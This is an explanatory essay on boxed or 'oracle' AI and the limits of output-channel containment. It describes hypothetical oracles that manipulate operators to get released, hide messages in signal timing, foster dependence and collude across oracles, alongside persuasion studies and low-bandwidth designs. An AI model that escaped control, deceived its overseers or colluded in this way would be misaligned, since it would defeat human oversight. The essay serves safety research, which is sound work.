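# Designated output channels as the boundary of an AI system's permitted influence

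## What a designated output channel is, and two ways it can fail

A designated output channel is the one interface through which the designers of an AI system intend it to affect anything outside itself. It is one of several safety measures that limit what a system can affect, so that safety depends less on the system's goals. The best-known example is the oracle, an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied ways to control an oracle because making a superintelligent system safe in general had turned out harder than expected, and they found considerable difficulties even in this narrow case. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) notes that designers can turn essentially any artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities across many tasks, into an oracle by constraining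 its interaction with the world.

Channels differ greatly in how much information they let out. A single lamp lets out very little. When an engineer asks whether a bridge design will carry a given load, the system lights the lamp for yes or leaves it dark for no, which conveys one bit. A text channel lets out far more, since the same engineer can ask how to strengthen the bridge and receive three pages of instructions. A tool call is a structured request that an AI model emits and other software carries out, such as an order for forty steel beams from a named supplier. The designers decide which tools exist and what each will accept, and a request can take effect without anyone reading it first.

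### Around the channel and through it

An effect goes *around* the channel when the system influences the outside by a route nobody designated, such as a network connection left open, a hidden file, or the physical side effects of its own circuits. The bridge oracle would do this if it copied itself onto the office network. An effect goes *through* the channel when the system emits the sort of output it is supposed to emit and a person or program acts on it. This happens if the oracle lights the lamp for yes and the engineer builds a bridge that falls, even though every containment measure worked as designed.

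Computer security researchers faced the first half of this problem in the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run an untrusted program without the program passing the customer's data to its owner. Some leaks use storage that other programs can read. Others use legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, in which a program can encode a few bits. The most awkward leaks use covert channels, which were not designed to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and a second program can read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson's remedy for the bill and the covert channels was to let the customer determine everything that goes into them. In the case of the bill, the vendor publishes its terms and the customer computes the amount in advance, so the program cannot hide data in it.

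That remedy does not apply to an oracle's answer, because an engineer who could work out the answer in advance would not need to ask. Lampson also set aside the possibility that the program would fail to perform as advertised. He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, though he noted that the customer at least keeps the incorrect outputs as evidence. That evidence may be hard to interpret when it comes from a capable oracle. Sarma and Hay warn in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) that an oracle's answers could be difficult to verify and could serve intricate plans unknown to the user.

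A proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, puts the split between the two routes into a formula. Their starting point is an AI that loses reward for changing the world. It maximises

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R measures how far the world differs from one in which nobody turned the AI on, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. To estimate R, the AI considers a very large number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write X for the event that the AI comes on, ¬X for the event that it stays off, and V_w for the values of all those variables in a possible world w. One version of the penalty is then

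R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

An AI under this penalty may do nothing useful, since any answer worth having changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt the message, O, which the AI sends along its output channel:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|.

Both probabilities are now conditional on the message, O. The comparison is between a world in which the AI sent O and one in which the AI stayed off and a random generator happened to produce the same O.

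Armstrong gives an example in the blog post *Reduced impact AI*. A comet is heading for Earth, governments have built a giant laser on the Moon, and nobody has enough data to aim it. The AI supplies the coordinates. If random fluctuations in a gas had typed out the same coordinates, the laser would still have destroyed the comet, so saving the planet adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI also started building factories, they would exist in the world where the AI supplied the coordinates but not in the world where the gas did, and the penalty would rise. The method therefore blocks influence outside the channel if the AI can estimate such probabilities at all, which is a large assumption.

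Restricting the AI to the output channel does not make the coordinates themselves safe. In the comments under *Reduced impact AI*, a reader suggested that the AI might fire in a way that shrinks the comet and drops the remainder on a city. Armstrong replied that an AI with the goal of saving humans would gain nothing by this. He may be right, but then the AI's goal protects the city without any help from the restriction. He agreed in the same discussion that the output channel is dangerous and needs other controls. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise say their method confines the risk to the output.

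Whether influence goes around the channel or through it also depends on how the designers define the channel. Armstrong proposed defining it as the signal on one particular wire and forbidding everyone to look at anything else. A commenter worried that the AI could encode a second message in the width of the pulses on that wire, alongside the coordinates. That message goes through the channel if the channel is the wire, but around it if the channel is the coordinates. Armstrong also observed that even a channel free of hidden messages conveys more than its content. When the laser hits the comet, everyone learns that the AI exists and works, and some of them will build more.

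Suppose that engineers solve the first problem completely and leave no route around the output channel. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from this assumption and observe that the AI can still affect the world through its answers. Containment removes every other output but does not change what readers do with the permitted one. For example, Everitt, Lea and Hutter describe a scheme in which the whole AI runs in encrypted form, so that its predictions are unreadable until a human with the secret key chooses to decrypt them. Once that human reads a decrypted answer, he is as open to its influence as any other reader.

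The designers also cannot complete the containment by sealing the output channel too. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a system from which no information escapes is "impossible, or at least pointless". Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, therefore describes the central difficulty as finding a channel that carries information important enough to matter but cannot be used to manipulate the operators.

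Physical containment is still useful. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong considers ruling out physical escape a definite achievement, because an AI in a well-designed box can escape only with human help. He also recommends narrow channels, since an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would need considerably longer to persuade someone to release it. But he adds that such an oracle could still push human development in a chosen direction through its answers.

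### A deliberately pessimistic model

Armstrong and O'Rourke build a small mathematical model of the danger posed by the permitted answers. They treat the oracle as a reward maximiser, an agent that takes whichever available action has the highest expected reward. If its reward were money, it would prefer a 50% chance of £10 to a certain £4. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects reward along the way.

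The process begins just after a human has asked a question. The agent chooses one output from the set

{o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}.

The ordinary outputs, o₁ to oₙ, lead to an end state in which the agent is still in its box. The output e leads, perhaps through a long chain of events, to somebody releasing the agent. Release gives the maximum possible reward and every other result gives strictly less, so the agent chooses e.

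The agent's choice depends only on the order of the rewards. If the reward is 0.99 for a perfectly accurate answer and 1 for release, the agent chooses e, and adding a million harmless answers to the set would not change that. A stronger box would not change it either, because e is an answer like the others and leaves through the permitted channel.

The result follows directly from the model's assumptions that a releasing output e exists, that the agent can identify it, and that no other output gives the agent a higher reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call these assumptions deliberately pessimistic. They describe a worst case and offer no evidence that any existing system has such an output within reach. They assume the worst because nobody knows how powerful AI systems may become, how easily answers can manipulate people, or what precautions users will take. Those uncertainties matter much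 less if a design gives the agent no motive to choose e, even when e exists and the agent has found it. As a mild present-day parallel, they cite news aggregators that show readers stories agreeing with their existing views.

The model also includes only one bad outcome, the oracle's release, but a wrong answer about a bridge can kill people while the oracle stays in its box. A design that deals with e therefore addresses only one of the effects the agent can have through the channel, the one it has most to gain from.

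Designers can take e out of the set, or they can arrange the rewards so that the agent gains no reward from being released. The second approach relies on episodes, which are bounded periods of activity in which an agent can earn reward. A chess program that scores a point for a win and then starts afresh has episodes one game long. If the oracle's episode ends before anybody acts on its answer, it can't gain reward by bringing about a later release, though somebody might still release it by mistake or for reasons of their own.

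### Causal graphs, interventions and honest forecasts

The difference between having an effect and having a reason to produce it is easier to see in a causal graph. This is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that it directly affects, for example

rain → wet road → longer braking distance.

To study an agent, researchers mark one node in the graph as its decision and another as its reward, or utility. The agent has what is usually called an instrumental control incentive when it has reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a criterion for graphs with a single decision. The incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the variable and on to the reward. In the paper's example of a student, the criterion allows an incentive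 to control class attendance and the test result, but not illness. A chain shows only that the incentive is possible, and whether it exists depends on the actual probabilities and rewards.

For an oracle whose reward depends on how events turn out, the graph contains the chain

answer → reader's action → outcome → reward.

The reader's action lies in the middle of this chain, so the oracle may have an incentive to control it. If the designers cut the last arrow and reward the oracle on some other basis, the chain no longer creates that incentive. The first two arrows remain, so the answer influences the reader as much as before.

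An arrow in such a graph is a claim about the effect of intervening on a variable, which means setting it rather than observing it. Someone who sees a barometer falling has reason to expect rain, but not if they pushed the needle down themselves. Past readings alone cannot settle which way the arrows run, and the direction matters for incentives. *Agent Incentives* (2021) compares two diagrams that give identical probabilities whatever the agent does. Only the diagram that follows the true causal structure identifies the variable that the agent has an incentive to control. A designer who knows only that readers' actions and rewards are correlated therefore does not yet know whether an oracle would benefit from changing those actions.

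Many proposals reward an oracle for forecasting, so their designers need a score that gives it an incentive to forecast honestly. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a rule as proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected penalty.

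Take an event that has a fixed chance of 0.4, and let the penalty be the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is the Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists among the strictly proper rules. With probability 0.6 the event fails to happen and the forecaster loses q², and with probability 0.4 it happens and the forecaster loses (1 − q)². Following the general expression in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), with the sign reversed to make it a loss, the expected loss is

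0.6q² + 0.4(1 − q)² = 0.24 + (q − 0.4)².

Reporting 0.4 therefore gives an average penalty of 0.24. Reporting 0, the better guess if the forecast must be yes or no, gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, and reporting 1 gives 0.60. The 0.24 comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no forecast can average less while the chance stays at 0.4.

The calculation holds because the forecast does not affect the chance of the event. But forecasts sent through an output channel reach people who may act on them. If announcing 0 led people to prevent the event, the forecaster would lose nothing, and the scoring rule would favour reporting 0 over reporting 0.4.

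## The question-answering box: why answers carry influence

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong argues that an oracle is easier to make safe than an AI that acts freely in the world, partly because people can agree on what they want from one. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give a free agent different values, and any of those sets of values would take a very long time to describe. But they could all accept the same specification for an oracle, that it stay in its box and answer questions accurately. Armstrong remarks that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi matters for a safe agent but not for a safe oracle.

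An oracle that meets the specification will answer Hitler as accurately as it answers Gandhi. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant pages of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities, Bostrom warns that people might misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended. He compares the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives on its own. He thinks a genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, and that an owner who would tightly confine a genie might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints. But each type could more or less emulate the others, so the choice affects how people control the system more than what it could eventually bring about. Bostrom also thinks it is less obvious than it seems which type is safest,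 since so much may depend on one human operator.

### The precautions

Armstrong's paper summarises methods of control that *Thinking inside the box* analyses at greater length. The simplest are physical. Designers put the machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, give it no moving parts to control, and perhaps surround it with explosives that a human can set off. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to clever ones because an AI might hack an advanced lock with only a blinking light but could not break through a wall.

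Designers can also limit what the oracle remembers and learns. Resetting it after each run prevents it from developing some long-term plans. Keeping information from it works less well, because it learns something about the people asking from every question, and they cannot know how much.

To catch an oracle that lies, Armstrong suggests asking only questions that humans could answer themselves given enough time, then checking a random sample of the answers. The operators must draw the sample after the answers arrive, so that the oracle cannot behave well only on the questions they check. If they check 1,000 answers and find no errors, the oracle's error rate is probably below 0.3%, because an oracle with that error rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). This bound does not depend on how many questions they asked in total, so a million answers could still include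 nearly 3,000 wrong ones.

Another check is to put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie then succeeds only if they all tell it. But both checks detect only false answers. If an oracle had five true answers and chose the one that would most change the reader's behaviour, it would pass.

Armstrong therefore sees the most room for improvement in the oracle's motivation. He warns that training by human feedback could make matters worse. The system would learn that people reward certain responses, so it would learn to model and influence those people. He also mentions making an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect humans, an idea that later designs develop in detail. He calls the search for control methods "generally discouraging", though he still considers oracles strictly safer than general AI.

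### Three routes from an answer to the world

Armstrong worried most about deliberate manipulation. An advanced oracle could promise its operators a world without poverty or disease, find the argument that works best on each of them, and play rival institutions against one another. It could also supply a brilliant technical design with a hidden flaw that serves its own purposes. These tactics require a system that selects answers for their effect on the reader. A system trained to win approval might learn to do this without anything like malice, flattering its readers because flattery earned reward.

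True information changes decisions as well. If a health ministry asks how to reduce deaths from malaria, an oracle might truthfully recommend bed nets, a vaccine or draining a particular marsh. Each answer sends money and staff to different places, so the oracle's choice of answer affects who survives. It has to mention one option first, and it has this influence even if it picks the order at random. One contributor to *Superintelligence 16*, a later discussion in the same reading group, concluded that an oracle choosing how to answer such questions is "moonlighting as a sovereign". Some forecasts also help to bring about what they predict.

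Dependence builds up over many answers. Armstrong's paper raises the possibility that an oracle becomes so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does. For example, an electricity company might ask an oracle every morning which power lines to repair. After ten years of good advice, the engineers who used to decide might have retired without being replaced. The company would no longer be able to check the answers, and switching the oracle off would cause blackouts.

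Of these three routes, only manipulation requires bad intent, or at least an incentive that has the same effect. True information and dependence require only an accurate oracle and people who act on its answers. Both would remain if the oracle's reward no longer depended on its readers' actions, and both grow stronger as the oracle becomes more accurate, because people have more reason to follow its advice.

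### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about advanced AI had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would also drive the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied the same year that this distinction would not make a powerful system safe by default.

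The best argument for the tool is that it need not consider what its reader will do. A route planner ranks routes by length or travel time, not by what will happen once the user has seen them. A contributor to *Superintelligence 16* suggested the name "Ivory Tower AI" for a system that works out plans without modelling the effects of its own advice. Such a system would have no reason to manipulate anyone. Another contributor stressed that a tool does nothing until someone prompts it, so a person has a pause in which to reject the plan. That contributor thought critics kept missing this point because they demanded proof of safety, while the tool's defenders wanted an engineering measure that lowers the risk.

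In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay on why an oracle would not be harmless by default, Yudkowsky had already made his best argument, which starts from the work an answer requires. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not feel they are pursuing a goal, but the answer relies on a functioning brain and on a watch they once decided to buy. A machine that answers very hard questions must decide what to investigate, which results to keep and perhaps how to improve its own code. It is already steering towards a narrow target, and Yudkowsky considered a powerful optimiser with different values frightening "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". One member of the reading group understood Bostrom to hold a similar view, that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so tools may share the dangers of agents.

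Yudkowsky shows that a strong oracle needs goals about its own thinking, but not that it needs goals about its readers. Karnofsky's proposal depends on that distinction. But a small change to the product can combine the two kinds of goals. A member of the reading group imagined a version of Google Maps that gives drivers different routes to prevent traffic jams. This program would choose its advice for its effect on what drivers do, although every driver could still ignore the advice.

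Human inspection is also less useful when the plan is complicated. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but a plan to eliminate a disease may have thousands of consequences, and the system has to choose which ones to describe. *Superintelligence 15* makes this point about systems that preview their actions. If the system's model of human values contains an error it hasn't detected, it cannot identify which details ought to alarm people. The reading group also discussed a commercial problem. People are slow, so a firm that uses a tool has a reason to remove the person and let the software act.

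### How far text alone moves people

For a long time, the main evidence about whether an AI could talk its way out of a box came from role-playing. In 2002 Yudkowsky reported experiments in which he played a boxed AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper, who would receive $10 for keeping him in. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recounts that he persuaded three of five gatekeepers by argument alone to let him out.

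These games showed that a person playing the AI can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper to let it out, which some people had doubted, but they prove little else. Three successes in five attempts fit a true success rate anywhere between roughly 15% and 95%, even if the volunteers had been a random sample, which they weren't. The gatekeepers stood to lose $10 at most by letting the pretend AI out. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations private, so nobody else can study what persuaded the volunteers.

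Much better evidence now exists, though it concerns political opinions and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an unidentified partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or a leading AI model that the researchers had told to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

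| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion beyond control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

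*Artificial Influence* (2023) listed reasons to expect such a result before anyone had shown it. An AI system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, it never tires, and it has no reputation to protect. The experiments point to a simpler explanation, the length and speed of the AI's replies. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, that number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, though this is a correlation. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, the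 experiment cannot separate their effects.

The accuracy result is more worrying for anyone who relies on the reader as a safeguard. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how much it actually had (r = 0.05). Karnofsky's tool leaves the final decision to a human who reads the output. These participants had only a few minutes and no means of checking claims. Operators with a week and a laboratory would probably do better, but they would still need to test an answer as well as read it carefully.

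The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. So the effect extends beyond answers on a questionnaire, at least when the decision costs no more than a pound.

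Most of the persuasive effect did not last. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

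Hackenburg and colleagues also review other recent studies, whose findings are mixed. Some found that chatbots can shift voters' preferences and can talk people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them. But in an earlier 2026 experiment on political action, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that changes in attitude did not reliably go with changes in behaviour, and that conversations packed with information did less to make people act. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the ordinary use of an oracle and found that conversational AI increased political knowledge about as effectively as people's own internet searches.

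Unlike these participants, an oracle's operators ask the questions and may be experts, and nobody has told the oracle to change their minds. No participant was asked to release an AI, or to do anything else they had firm orders not to do. A 13-point shift in average agreement is weak evidence about whether one trained gatekeeper would give way. The results do show that text alone can substantially influence ordinary people, even between strangers and within fifteen minutes.

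The rapid fading protects an oracle's operators less than it might seem to, because people can act before their opinions drift back, and many decisions can't be reversed. The participants who gave money to Save the Children did not get it back when their enthusiasm wore off. Similarly, if an oracle persuades a ministry to drain a marsh, the minister's later doubts won't restore it. Fading helps most where people can wait and reconsider before they act.

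Restricting the channel by holding the AI to human message length and speed also reduced its effect, by 4.2 points. With messages of about 55 words, the AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, as much as some of the world's best debaters did after coaching.

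## A short list of permitted answers: the low-bandwidth oracle

An AI limited to messages of 55 words can still choose from an enormous number of them. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, specifying one sequence would take almost 550 bits. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but many are arguments. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a much more tightly limited AI, the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of answers that its operators approved in advance.

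The operators begin by writing the list

L = {l₁, l₂, …, l_m}.

The oracle can choose only answers on the list L, so it cannot choose e, the output that would get it released. This works only if the operators are right that every item on L is safe. One way to build the list is to estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm, and permit only shorter messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating K. Building a safe list is easier when people write the answers themselves. If L is a list of company names, for example, the oracle cannot use its answer to argue with anybody.

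The reward supplies the rest of the question. Suppose the operators want to know which company's shares will do best over the next week. They read the oracle's answer, o, perhaps buy some shares, and a week later pay the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the final rank of the one the oracle named. With 101 companies, naming the best earns 1, the eleventh best 0.9 and the worst 0. The operators need not even write down what they want. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could deduce it, which would allow questions where people recognise a good answer only when they see it. An oracle that can do this knows its judges well, and it would need the same knowledge to manipulate them.

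The oracle must also seek reward only within the current episode. An oracle that sought reward over many years might give an answer that scores poorly this week to enrich a company that would later build it a larger computer. It could spread such a plan over many answers, each harmless on its own.

### When the announcement changes the result

The operators read the answer before anyone scores it, so naming a company may push up its share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answer does not depend on whether people know it. They also accept questions that are "top answer preserving". To define these, they add a blank answer, ∅, to the list. A reward R is top answer preserving if and only if

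argmax over o′ in L of E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax over o′ in L of E(R(o′)).

Here argmax gives the answer with the highest expected reward. The left side is the best answer if the oracle stays silent, and the right side is the best answer if it speaks. If the two agree, the oracle gives the same answer it would give if nobody were going to read it.

Suppose that if the oracle said nothing, share A would rise by 5% in the week, B by 4% and C by 1%. If naming a share adds half a percentage point to its rise, naming B would lift it only to 4.5%, so A remains the best answer. If naming a share adds two points, B would rise by 6% when named and beat A, so the oracle gets full marks for naming either one. If naming a share adds five points, the oracle can make any of the three come first. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this the worst kind of question, because the oracle is deciding the outcome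 more than describing it.

Announcing a prediction can also make it false. If an oracle tells every driver which road will be emptiest, that road fills up. Armstrong had noticed this in an earlier blog post, *Confirmed Selective Oracle*, where he conceded that an oracle might only manage to name a stock in the top ten, because people's reaction to hearing the best one would change the result. He was willing to accept this loss of accuracy, provided that the subject was not one where predictions generally defeat themselves.

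The operators can't directly observe whether a question preserves its top answer, since they never see the same week both with and without the announcement. They have to judge how strongly people will react to it. This judgment is easy for a small investor who keeps the answer private, but hard for a central bank that publishes it.

Some answers have no obvious score even after the outcome is known. A foundation might ask which project on its list is most likely to succeed, fund that project, and see it go fairly well. Without a comparison, nobody knows whether the oracle helped. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the foundation also fund a project drawn at random from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its own choice did. The people who judge the two projects can do so entirely subjectively. The random draw prevents the oracle from choosing a weak project for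 comparison, but it also means the foundation spends half its money on a project picked by chance.

In 2019 Armstrong repeated the example in *Contest*, a blog post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles. Here the foundation chooses among a million AI safety projects and compares the two teams after a year. Picking one project from a million takes 20 bits, so the list is short only compared with free text. The judges might favour the oracle's team because the oracle chose it. One entrant addressed that bias in a different question, which asked for the most unfairly overlooked comment on a web forum. The judges would score the oracle's choice alongside a few random comments without knowing which was which.

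The same entrant suggested asking the oracle for the most serious bug in a piece of software. Each permitted answer would be a place in the code and a type of bug. Experts would search there and reward the oracle according to what they found. For a program with a million lines and four types of bug, the list has four million entries, or about 22 bits, but a useless answer wastes only the experts' time.

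A third entry was much riskier. People would list possible courses of action, carry out the one the oracle chose, and later reward the oracle according to how good the consequences seemed. Another contributor imagined that a hostile AI was about to emerge, take over, and give the oracle the maximum reward. If one of the listed actions would stop the hostile AI, the oracle would choose a different one. People wrote the list and might have found nothing wrong with any action on it, but they could not approve consequences that only the oracle foresaw.

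### What five bits can do

The cost of a short list is easiest to see with numbers. A chemist has 1,024 compounds and knows that exactly one of them works, with no idea which. She tests them one at a time until she finds it. The oracle knows the answer and may send b bits, which is enough to name one of 2ᵇ equal groups. If it tells the truth, the expected number of tests is

(2¹⁰⁻ᵇ + 1) / 2.

| Bits in the answer | Permitted answers | Compounds left to search | Expected tests |
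|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 512.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 512 | 256.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |

A five-bit answer saves 496 of a possible 511.5 tests, or 97% of the benefit of a full answer. But a short list would provide no benefit if the chemist had asked for the design of a new compound, because nobody could have put that design on the list.

She saves those tests only because the answer changes what she does. If she tested the compounds in the same order whatever the oracle replied, the answer would be useless to her, but also harmless. If she follows the answer, a hostile oracle can use the same five bits to choose among 32 futures, one for each group she might test first.

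A false answer alone does little harm here. If the oracle names the wrong group, the chemist wastes 32 tests and then needs an average of 496.5 more, for a total of 528.5. That is only 16 more than she would have needed without an oracle, and she learns that the answer was false. The oracle could do more harm if one group contained a compound that explodes when heated. If the oracle answered at random, she would start with that group one time in 32. An oracle that chose its answers to cause the explosion could send her there every time.

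This gives a general limit. Let p be the probability of some disaster when the answer is picked at random from a list of k and people treat it as they would the oracle's own answer. Since p is the average of the probabilities for the k answers, even the most dangerous answer cannot raise the probability above k × p. With 32 permitted answers, a one-in-a-million disaster becomes at most a 32-in-a-million disaster. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* uses a related scale. It measures a process by how unlikely a random choice would be to do as well by the process's own standards, and converts the result to bits, so a one-in-32 result counts as five bits. The k × p limit assumes that nothing except the answer gets out. If the oracle can also vary how long it waits before replying, it has more than 32 possible messages.

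The limit also offers little protection when random answers are already dangerous. If a general will launch missiles whenever a lamp lights up, a random signal starts a war half the time, and one bit determines whether millions of people live or die. Choosing one forum comment out of a million takes 20 bits but has almost no effect. The physics paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without that information. But disorder measures how many possibilities remain, not how much they matter. Operators who want to limit harm therefore have to consider what people will do after each answer, as well as the length of the list.

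### How influence grows with the number of messages

Economists have studied the same tradeoff with advisers who have their own interests. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2019, revised June 2026) ask how much an adviser gains from being allowed more messages. In their model, the adviser commits in advance to a rule for choosing messages based on the facts. The reader knows the rule, draws the correct conclusions and does what is best for herself.

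Suppose a committee can fund one of ten research programmes. Exactly one will work, and each has the same chance. The committee gains 1 by funding the right programme, loses 1 by funding a wrong one and gets 0 by keeping its money, so it funds a programme only if the chance of success is at least 50%. One adviser wants the committee to choose well, while another just wants the money spent. The middle column of this table follows from these payoffs, and the last column comes from Aybas and Turkel's formula.

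| Permitted messages | Committee's average gain with a helpful adviser | How often the spending adviser gets a programme funded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 100% |

With five messages, the helpful adviser names the right programme if it is one of the first four and otherwise tells the committee to keep its money. The spending adviser always recommends one of the first five. It names the right one if it is among those five and otherwise picks one of them at random. Each recommendation is correct exactly half the time, which is just enough for the committee to follow it. The committee therefore always spends its money, as the spending adviser wants, but gains nothing on average.

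So restricting this channel from ten messages to five would remove 60% of the possible benefit without reducing the spending adviser's influence. The tradeoff was much better for the compounds, where five bits preserved almost all the benefit. A short list's tradeoff between usefulness and influence depends on how the answers fit the decision.

Aybas and Turkel also prove a limit for every problem of this type. If the adviser's worst possible payoff counts as zero, going from k messages to k + 1 raises the adviser's best achievable payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A third message can therefore at most triple that payoff, while a thirty-third can add no more than about 6.5%. In the committee's case, going from four messages to five raises the payoff by exactly the limit. Most of the protection therefore comes from making the list very short, and cutting it from 1,000 entries to 900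 guarantees hardly any extra protection.

These results assume a reader who knows the adviser's rule, which is why the committee never loses on average. Nobody knows an unfamiliar oracle's rule, so a committee that took each of its recommendations as certain could fund a wrong programme every time. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a designer who faces this uncertainty when deciding how much information to give an AI that may not share her aims. If she can bound how much the additional data might reveal, that bound also limits both the good and the harm the AI can do with the data.

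A partial answer can be worse than none. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who do further research after hearing an AI's advice. If advice is harmful because it changes what they go on to investigate, it can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens their decision and only later improves it. For instance, a doctor who would have ordered a scan might skip it after an oracle answers "probably benign", even though that answer, unlike a full diagnosis, doesn't make the scan unnecessary.

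Other people may read the answer too. In announcing an early version of the oracle designs, *Oracle paper* described the aim in cryptographic terms: Alice should get her answer while Eve, an eavesdropper, learns nothing she can use. This is difficult for the bug-finding oracle, because an attacker can exploit the same true answer that the owner needs to repair the bug. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study this conflict in games where a defender's gain is always an attacker's loss. In one game, a treasure lies in one of two places, each player searches one of them, and they split the treasure if both find it. Without advice, the defender wins half of it on average. She wins three quarters on average if she alone learns where it is, but only half if the AI tells both players.

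Their main theorem concerns players who know the game but lack the computing power to solve it. If the AI always gives the defender enough help to find her best strategy, and the attacker can see the same advice and compute at least as well, then he can always find his best strategy too, because once he has hers he only needs to solve a set of linear equations. But Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which telling both players part of the truth gives the defender all the help she could get and the attacker none, while telling them everything would not. A restricted channel can therefore be better for its intended reader than an open one, if the designers know what to leave out.

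### When separate limits combine

Suppose the chemist's employers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but she wants all ten bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider what happens if she asks one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each has a list of 32 safe answers, so together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and nobody has approved the combinations. If one combination would get both oracles released, and neither receives its reward until both have answered, each has reason to supply its half.

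The remedy is for the operators to ask the first oracle for the first half, verify it, give the oracle its reward and shut it down before they ask the second. The first oracle then gains nothing from the combined message, because its reward no longer depends on what the second one adds.

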